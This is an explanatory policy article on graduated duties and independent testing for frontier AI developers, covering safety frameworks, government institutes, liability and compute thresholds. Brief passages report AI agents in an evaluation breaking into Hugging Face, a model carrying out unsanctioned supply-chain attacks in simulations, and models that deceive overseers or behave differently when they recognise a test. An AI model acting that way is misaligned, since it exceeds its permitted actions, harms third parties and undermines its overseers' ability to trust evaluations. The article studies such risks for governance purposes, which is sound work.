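# Graduated responsibility and independent scientific checks for frontier AI developers

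## Frontier AI developers and how they are checked today

Frontier AI developers are companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These companies largely write their own safety rules, test their own models and report their own results, and they admit outside testers mostly by voluntary agreement. Two ideas recur in proposals to change this arrangement. One is graduated responsibility, in which a developer's duties and liability would increase with the capability and risk of its models. The other is independent checks, in which people whose conclusions the developer does not control would examine its models or its safety claims.

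### Frontier models and their developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave an early definition of frontier models: highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples included a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and one that evades human control through deception. Its 24 authors worked at universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

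The word "could" matters in this definition because a developer has to run its tests before anyone knows what a model can do. A rule that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would apply too late. The paper leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that searches only for toxic molecules, on the grounds that more targeted rules might suit them better. It also says that its wording is too imprecise for a regulation.

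The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a wider definition in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The definition covers models at the frontier of specialised fields, as well as robots and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with relatively little human intervention) built on frontier models. It is based on capability and, unlike some laws, sets no fixed cut-off for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

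Few companies develop the most advanced AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the danger levels that companies set for their models, treats Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the three major developers. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have safety policies for frontier models. In China, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

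### The stages at which risk arises

A model can acquire abilities during training that its developer neither planned nor noticed. Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem. The trained parameters, or weights, are also worth stealing, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision.

Developers often start using a model inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, before they release it. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments. A model that automated AI research could speed up work on still more dangerous models even if no customer ever used it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them list automated AI research or self-improvement as a threat. Testing also carries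 risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Once a model is released, some users will try to get around its safeguards, and no developer can reliably stop all of them. Others will connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choice), which may make it more capable. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information emerged after release. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies and may never learn what people have done with them. The World Internet Conference report proposes dividing responsibility according to the control each party actually has over models, interfaces, permissions and applications.

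### How company safety frameworks began

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that it would probably not be enough. They wanted governments to create processes for setting safety standards, require registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were developing, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Under the standards they proposed for developers, a company would assess a model's dangers before release, bring in external experts, base decisions about whether and how to release the model on the assessed risk, and monitor it after release. Later proposals also call for independent checks and for responsibilities that increase with risk.

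Companies acted before legislators did. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September of that year. Such a document is generally called a safety framework. It contains a developer's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what safeguards each result requires.

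At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. There were still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) assembled the public versions of all the frameworks for *Silent Revision*.

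The Seoul commitments have twenty signatories, including the three companies that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* studies most closely. DeepSeek is not a signatory, although the paper describes the commitments as adopted by all the frontier companies.

### What the frameworks contain and who applies them

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

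| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the trained parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will stop deploying a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop developing one | 8 |
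| Full elicitation | Tests that bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the framework | 12 |

The more developed frameworks use if-then commitments. The company describes a threat model, meaning a plausible way an AI model's capabilities could lead to a catastrophe. It then sets the capability threshold at which this would become possible, tests the AI model against that threshold, and commits to specific safeguards if the model crosses it.

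Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, with stricter duties at the higher one. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to suitable equipment, it can complete the whole engineering process without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI set these thresholds itself and decides whether a model has reached them.

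Developers report how they applied their rules in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany individual models. All twelve frameworks mention accountability in some form, though METR describes that element only as "intentions" to implement oversight. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It also found that the leading companies' frameworks were fuller than before but had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* criticizes companies for setting threshold levels ad hoc and with limited justification. It also notes that one developer's precautions protect the public less if its competitors do not take comparable ones, a problem no company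 can solve alone.

A company can also rewrite its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, but such scores apply only to the versions reviewed, and Anthropic alone has issued nine versions of its policy. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if merely mentioning the commitment or its type counts as disclosure. On the stricter measure, 70% of weakened commitments went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

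These percentages need some caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Repeat runs agreed closely, but a model may repeat its own mistakes. The differences between companies are easier to verify. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to safety frameworks and their revision, but the companies still write the frameworks.

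### What the government institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, one of the institute's own publications, records that it began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it tests leading models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists what it tested in its first two years: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence on people.

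The AI Security Institute gets early access to models by collaborating with the companies. It is not a regulator, and the companies decide what to release. According to techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, the institute's tests are meant to serve as early warnings and a "supplementary layer of oversight", not to certify a system as safe or unsafe. The institute publishes selected results but keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Some of the published results are unwelcome to the developer. In September 2026, for example, the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

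The American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025), the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), named with President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to NIST's page for the centre, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The same small office is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

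The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, which continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model is able to do, including things it would otherwise refuse to do. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because anyone can download them, and in 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

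The centre's position is weak. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST's news pages in early December list new examples, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. But this guidance does not show the public how particular models performed, and Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on that had stopped.

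### Grading duties and checking them

Graduated responsibility and independent checks both exist today, but separately. Under a company framework with capability thresholds, a developer's duties increase as its models become more capable, but the developer itself judges which thresholds they have reached. The government institutes examine models from outside, but their findings place no further duties on the developer. A law could likewise impose heavier duties at each capability threshold while letting companies certify their own compliance, or it could require the same outside examination of every developer regardless of how capable its models are.

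Under a voluntary scheme created by an American executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The test that identifies those models is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The administration completed its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even a well-designed threshold depends on whoever measures models against it. Checking every model the same way avoids that dependence, but it spreads a small number of qualified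 testers over models that may pose little danger.

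## Why responsibility might grow with capability and risk

Graduated responsibility has three parts: ordered levels, a rule that assigns each model to a level, and a list of duties for each level. Each level adds duties to those of the level below. The developer's liability, its legal responsibility to pay for harm, also rises with each level.

A developer's duties can depend on a model's capability, its risk, or both. Capability is what a model can do. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and it depends partly on safeguards, so a developer that tightly restricts access to a model lowers the risk without changing the capability. Capability thresholds, which METR lists among the common elements of company frameworks, take both into account. A model that reaches one triggers a duty to add safeguards, which lower the risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025)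 says such tiers also give developers, regulators and the public a shared structure for debating how much risk is acceptable.

Official documents tend to use other names for this idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls a company's version of it "responsible capability scaling". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes proportionate regulation, which matches an organisation's obligations to the associated risk so that the organisation has the resources to comply and can still innovate. California's legislators then stated in the findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

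Negligence law already works roughly this way, because it requires greater care when the foreseeable danger is greater. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only form of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But courts normally apply it after someone has been harmed, and graduated responsibility would also impose duties in advance.

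### How it differs from other ways of assigning duties

The simplest alternative is to give every developer the same duties, whatever its models can do. Another is to base the rules on how a system is used. The European Union's AI Act does this for most AI systems, sorting them into four classes from prohibited to minimal risk. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), systems for employment, law enforcement or the courts count as high-risk and must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. The same language model could therefore face strict rules when an employer uses it to sort job applications and light ones when a shop uses it to write advertisements.

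The Act also has a separate, graduated scheme for general-purpose models. All providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for products built on language models, points out that both sets of rules apply when such a model is used in a high-risk setting. The provider is responsible for the model, while the deployer, the organisation using it, is responsible for how it is used.

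Grading by company size can produce very different results from grading by capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a law would cover a rich company whose models were harmless and miss a small one whose model was dangerous. Some bills mix the two approaches. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a lowest tier for any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The next tier adds tests of revenue and spending and requires an annual independent audit.

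Limits on who may use a model are separate from the duties placed on its developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), company frameworks and compute-based laws set out what developers must do as capability rises but barely address which customers may obtain that capability. A developer's duties at higher levels might include restricting access, but they would still bind the developer, whereas a licence to use dangerous tools would bind the customer.

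The case for graduated responsibility rests on four premises:

1. Possible harm rises with capability.
2. The developer is best placed to know about the danger and reduce it.
3. Equal duties would be too heavy for small developers or too light for the largest.
4. Someone can identify a model's level before it does harm.

### Does harm rise with capability?

A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon and correct the novice's mistakes helps an attacker far more than one that can only repeat a biology textbook, which offers little that a library would not. The risk is greater because running a trained model costs far less than creating one. As Anderljung and colleagues observed, many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

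Critics of model-based rules object that harm depends on how people use a model and how well society can defend itself. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this point. The same copywriting ability can help a company write internal messages or help a propagandist spread lies, and the developer cannot tell during development how the model will be used. A model that finds software flaws may benefit defenders more than attackers if defenders patch the flaws before attackers exploit them.

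Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it is useful to describe safety as a property of a model. They imagine a developer with a sophisticated agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a much weaker model trained on data about it. Together the two could create a danger that neither poses alone. Some risks, such as the theft of a secret training method, involve no model. A model that hundreds of millions of people depend on could also cause serious disruption if attackers corrupted it, even without catastrophic abilities of its own.

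These arguments weaken the link between capability and *expected* harm more than the link between capability and the *worst possible* harm, because a model's capabilities limit the harm it can do in any context. Rules on use also miss some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to detect this and may themselves be deceived. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, answers the slogan "regulate uses, not the technology" by noting that many regulated industries have rules at several stages of a product's life. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for outside scrutiny to increase with risk, alongside checks on customers and investment in society's resilience.

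So the premise supports heavier duties against severe harm, but it is no reason to abandon rules on use. Discrimination, fraud and invasions of privacy do not require a model near the frontier, and a scheme graded only by capability would do little about them.

### Is the developer the right party to hold responsible?

The developer chooses the training data, sees the model first and decides which safeguards to build. *From Turing to Tomorrow* contrasts this with downstream users, who may lack both the technical expertise and the information to judge what a model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how it tests them.

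But deployers and users also cause harm, and they know things the developer does not. A hospital knows which machines it has connected to a model, and a software company knows its customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would authorise joint and several liability across the whole chain of AI companies. Under that rule, an injured person can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties, which then settle their shares among themselves. In a summary of a companion bill, the institute (2026) also alleges that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller providers.

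None of this conflicts with graduated responsibility, which determines the extent of the developer's duties and allows others to have duties too. The European Act already divides duties in this way.

A developer may prefer not to know what risks its models pose. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on those companies to discover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same problem if a law covered only models with demonstrated dangerous properties, since a company could avoid the law by not looking for them. Graduated responsibility strengthens this incentive, because every dangerous ability a developer finds could move its model up a level and raise its costs. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or "credibly neutral third-party experts"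 making sure that developers investigate properly. If that is right, the developer's superior knowledge justifies giving it the duties but is a poor reason to let it choose its own level.

### Would graded duties protect small developers or the largest ones?

Suppose a thorough safety audit cost $5 million. That would be 0.5% of a $1 billion development budget, but 25% of a $20 million one. A legislature that wanted to impose the same duties on every developer would have to choose between a requirement that small developers could not afford and one that would be almost no burden for the largest.

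Graduated responsibility avoids this choice. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that developers below the threshold would escape the burden and that compliance would cost those above it a small fraction of what they spend on development. Belfield also expected that only a few companies could train frontier models, and that each would do so once or twice a year. Regulators are also short of time and technical skill, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want them to focus both on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

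Rules graded by use can spread the burden much more widely. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as broad enough to cover an employer that only advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.

But a threshold can become a barrier to new competitors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) calls audit and testing requirements a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier tier. A young company would pay little at first, then face several new costs just as it began to compete with established ones. Khan thinks the effect depends on where the threshold sits and who pays for compliance, neither of which OpenAI's proposal specifies.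 Later revisions of the rules can also favor incumbents, because a regulator that keeps updating its standards is continuously open to influence from the company that knows most about the technology.

More gradual steps or publicly funded testing could reduce the burden. Exempting small firms would remove it, but would conflict with the first premise, because a small firm can have a dangerous model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on outputs from an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, was no threat to public safety, but it shows that organisations with budgets far below those of frontier developers can obtain capable models. Exempting firms by size would accept some of that risk in return for more competition.

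Heavier duties might also drive development to countries with lighter ones. Belfield proposes making access to the most advanced chips conditional on compliance, and harmonising national rules so that a developer gains less by moving. As Belfield acknowledges, this assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. If better algorithms let developers manage with fewer chips, governments would lose much of their leverage.

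### Can anyone know the level in time?

Governments would ideally grade models by what the models can do, but they have fallen back on training compute, which is at best a rough guide to danger. Belfield explains that they use compute because a developer can state it before training starts, whereas people often learn of a model's abilities only after training or even after release.

Users have discovered abilities and faults in earlier models after their release. They found that language models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI deployed GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues, who collected these examples, add that there are too many possible tasks to test them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan suspect that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the relevant abilities until training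 ends, and perhaps even afterwards.

Even perfect tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* found that no major regulatory framework had defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specified a technical way to verify that a system met such a standard. Khan notes a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal, where several provisions depend on the undefined phrase "severe risk".

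One reply is to make the level provisional. Regulators would presume that a model more capable than any before it belonged at a high level, lower the level if tests justified this, and raise it again if new dangers appeared after release. Anderljung and colleagues recommended such a presumption for each new generation of the most advanced models. This approach would sometimes burden harmless models. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that a California State Assembly document quotes, says that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly.

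Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by applying the law to large developers as companies. Officials could then gather evidence about a model before anyone had agreed how dangerous it was. This approach determines which companies the law covers but leaves open how much each of them should do.

The weakest of the four premises is that a provisional level can be corrected later. This works for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model when someone discovers a new danger. Correcting the level of an open-weight model changes little, since copies are already in circulation, so the first assessment has to be right or cautious enough to allow for error.

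### The objection that some development should stop

Other critics think that graduated responsibility asks too little. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Graduated duties imply that developers may build AI at any level of capability if they meet the requirements for that level. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, no list of requirements is adequate, and publishing one would permit something that governments ought to forbid.

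A graded scheme can still include a prohibition. Anderljung and colleagues sketched release rules that range from unrestricted deployment to no deployment. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Blocking a release may come too late if the danger arises inside the company. Belfield therefore discusses requiring approval before training, which regulators would give only if satisfied that the risks were low enough.

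A conditional stop lifts once the developer produces adequate evidence of safety, whereas a permanent ban does not. Anyone who prefers the ban must believe either that no such evidence could exist or that officials under commercial and political pressure would accept too little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects a ban and favours slower progress, writing that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Amodei's company would lose its main business under a strict enough ban.

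Much of this again depends on the fourth premise. If tests can show in time that a model has reached a level where development must stop, a graded scheme can include the stop its critics want. Otherwise, the scheme may let a developer pass that point unnoticed, and the case for an earlier, simpler prohibition becomes stronger.

### Biosafety levels, nuclear hazards and large banks

In other fields, governments already impose stricter duties on more dangerous activities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an American hazard scale for AI modelled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. It also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading developers, much as bank supervisors work inside the largest banks.

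| System | What sets the level | What follows at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels 1 to 4 | How easily an organism infects people, how severe the disease is, whether treatments exist, and what the laboratory work involves | Restricted access and controlled airflow; at level 4, full-body pressurised suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated area |
| Nuclear hazard categories 3 to 1 (1 is the most hazardous) | How far serious harm could extend if radioactive material escaped: near the release, across the site, or beyond it | A safety analysis that the department must approve, binding operating limits, and more detailed analysis for greater hazards |
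| Supervision of large banks | Mainly total assets, along with cross-border business and links to other institutions | More capital and liquid assets, stress tests, plans for an orderly wind-down, and closer continuous supervision |

Biosafety levels fit AI best while a model remains inside the company, where the task is to prevent theft and accidents. They fit less well once the model is released. Microbiologists can often grade an organism by its history of causing disease, but a new model has no such history. High-containment laboratories are also designed to keep organisms in, whereas most developers train models for customers to use.

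The nuclear categories start from what an uncontrolled release could do, before considering the systems meant to prevent it. This feature transfers well to AI, where testing a model with its safeguards removed follows the same logic. Belfield also finds the comparison appealing because frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive good on the international nuclear export-control list.

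Physicists can calculate the harm that a given quantity of radioactive material could do, but no comparable formula connects training compute with danger. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as able to outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. The owner of a model also may not notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves its owner with less of it.

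Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to compare frontier AI developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not normally become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. A frontier model's safety likewise depends on continuing work, such as monitoring and protection against new attacks.

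The comparison with banks is limited because AI companies have no good equivalent of the balance sheet. A bank's size is part of the danger, because its failure spreads losses to everyone who dealt with it, and accountants can measure that size in dollars. An AI company's size is a weaker measure of risk, because it is only indirect evidence of what the company's models can do. Banks must also hold capital to absorb their losses, but if an AI model helped cause a pandemic, no amount of capital could absorb the harm.

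## How to decide which models carry heavier duties

A graded scheme needs a measurable quantity and a cut-off above which further duties begin. The quantity could be training compute, measured capability, assessed risk, the developer's revenue, or a model's position relative to the best current model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with the rule's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups might use revenue, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks might use tests of hacking ability. Legislators then have to consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters because a company left to judge whether a rule covers it can conclude that it does not. The California report gives an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

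| Trigger | Who can measure it, and when | How a developer could avoid it | How it could go wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before training; data-centre operators may be able to check | Stay just below the cut-off, or leave some stages of training out of the count | Efficient models fall below it, and harmless ones exceed it |
| Measured capability | The developer, or outside testers with access, once there is a model to test | Test weakly or not at all | Tests miss abilities, or the model recognises a test and behaves differently |
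| Assessed risk | Reviewers who know the test results, safeguards and release plans; before release and again after changes | Assume that safeguards will hold | Experts disagree about how likely harm is |
| Developer revenue | Accountants and tax authorities, after the financial year ends | Put AI development in a separate company | A small firm with a dangerous model escapes |
| Position relative to the best model | Anyone who can run the same tests on both models; again after each major release | Keep the best model private | A dangerous model drops a level when a better one appears |

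### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate of a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

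6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations is above the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that several American rules have used. Doubling both its parameters and its training tokens would quadruple the total to 1.44 × 10<sup>26</sup> and put the model above both thresholds.

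The developer chooses N and D, so it can state the total before training starts, as Belfield noted. The timing matters because, as the California report points out, a company can hardly follow rules about training data if it learns only after deployment that they apply to it.

The count is still open to dispute. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N should include only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below both thresholds. The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. A comment on the LessWrong forum, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimated that this later stage used almost as much computation as pretraining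 in xAI's Grok 4. If the two stages used equal amounts in the original worked example, the total would be 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a rule that counted only pretraining would miss half of it.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At that rate, the largest runs grow from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 17 months. A threshold that once covered a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones unless someone raises it, but raising it exempts models that achieve more with less compute.

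### Why compute and capability diverge

Developers keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as a fall in the compute needed for a given ability and as a rise in the ability achievable with a given amount of compute. If a rule uses a fixed compute threshold, models as capable as those it originally covered can later fall below the threshold, and models just below it become more capable every year.

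Patel and Han (2026) estimated the gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on different combinations of published recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. At that pace, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> model with about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and about 10<sup>25</sup> after two. An equally capable model could soon fall below the lower threshold.

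This projection is rough, because Patel and Han's largest experiments used less than a three-millionth of the compute in the worked example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. In its small experiments, all the innovations tested together improved efficiency about eightfold over an older type of network, whereas a 2024 estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold in ten years. The larger figure is equivalent to about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match the example model would fall below 10<sup>25</sup> in about 15 months. A regulator therefore cannot keep a compute threshold up to date by applying one standard correction for efficiency.

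Progress may also be speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. One possible explanation, from the forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time as it increased compute. If so, the rate may not last. Either way, the loss figures combine the effects of more compute with those of better methods.

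*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports on a review that METR carried out at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. A regulator that tracked only compute would therefore have missed any such acceleration.

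Distillation can widen the gap much more suddenly. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. A student with 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, one-hundredth of the total in the worked example. The student is unlikely to match its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks its developer selected.

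Capability can also rise after pretraining. Reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on tasks such as coding, and extra computation at the time of use lets the model reason at length or make several attempts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports signs of both effects, with progress speeding up around the time developers began using more of each. The two changes came too close together to tell how much each contributed, and one of the four measures, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. So the same model can fall on either side of a capability threshold depending on how much computation and which tools the testers allow, and a rule based on capability has to specify both.

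### What falling prices show

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster than training efficiency is estimated to have improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

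Lowering a training threshold 13-fold a year on this evidence would be a mistake. Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to use a model, which also depends on chip prices, competition and profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall in price at five- to tenfold and attributed only about threefold to better algorithms. A developer can also cut running costs without reducing training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters costs roughly half as much to run as one with 400 billion. Training the smaller model on 30 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training the larger one on 15 trillion, 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

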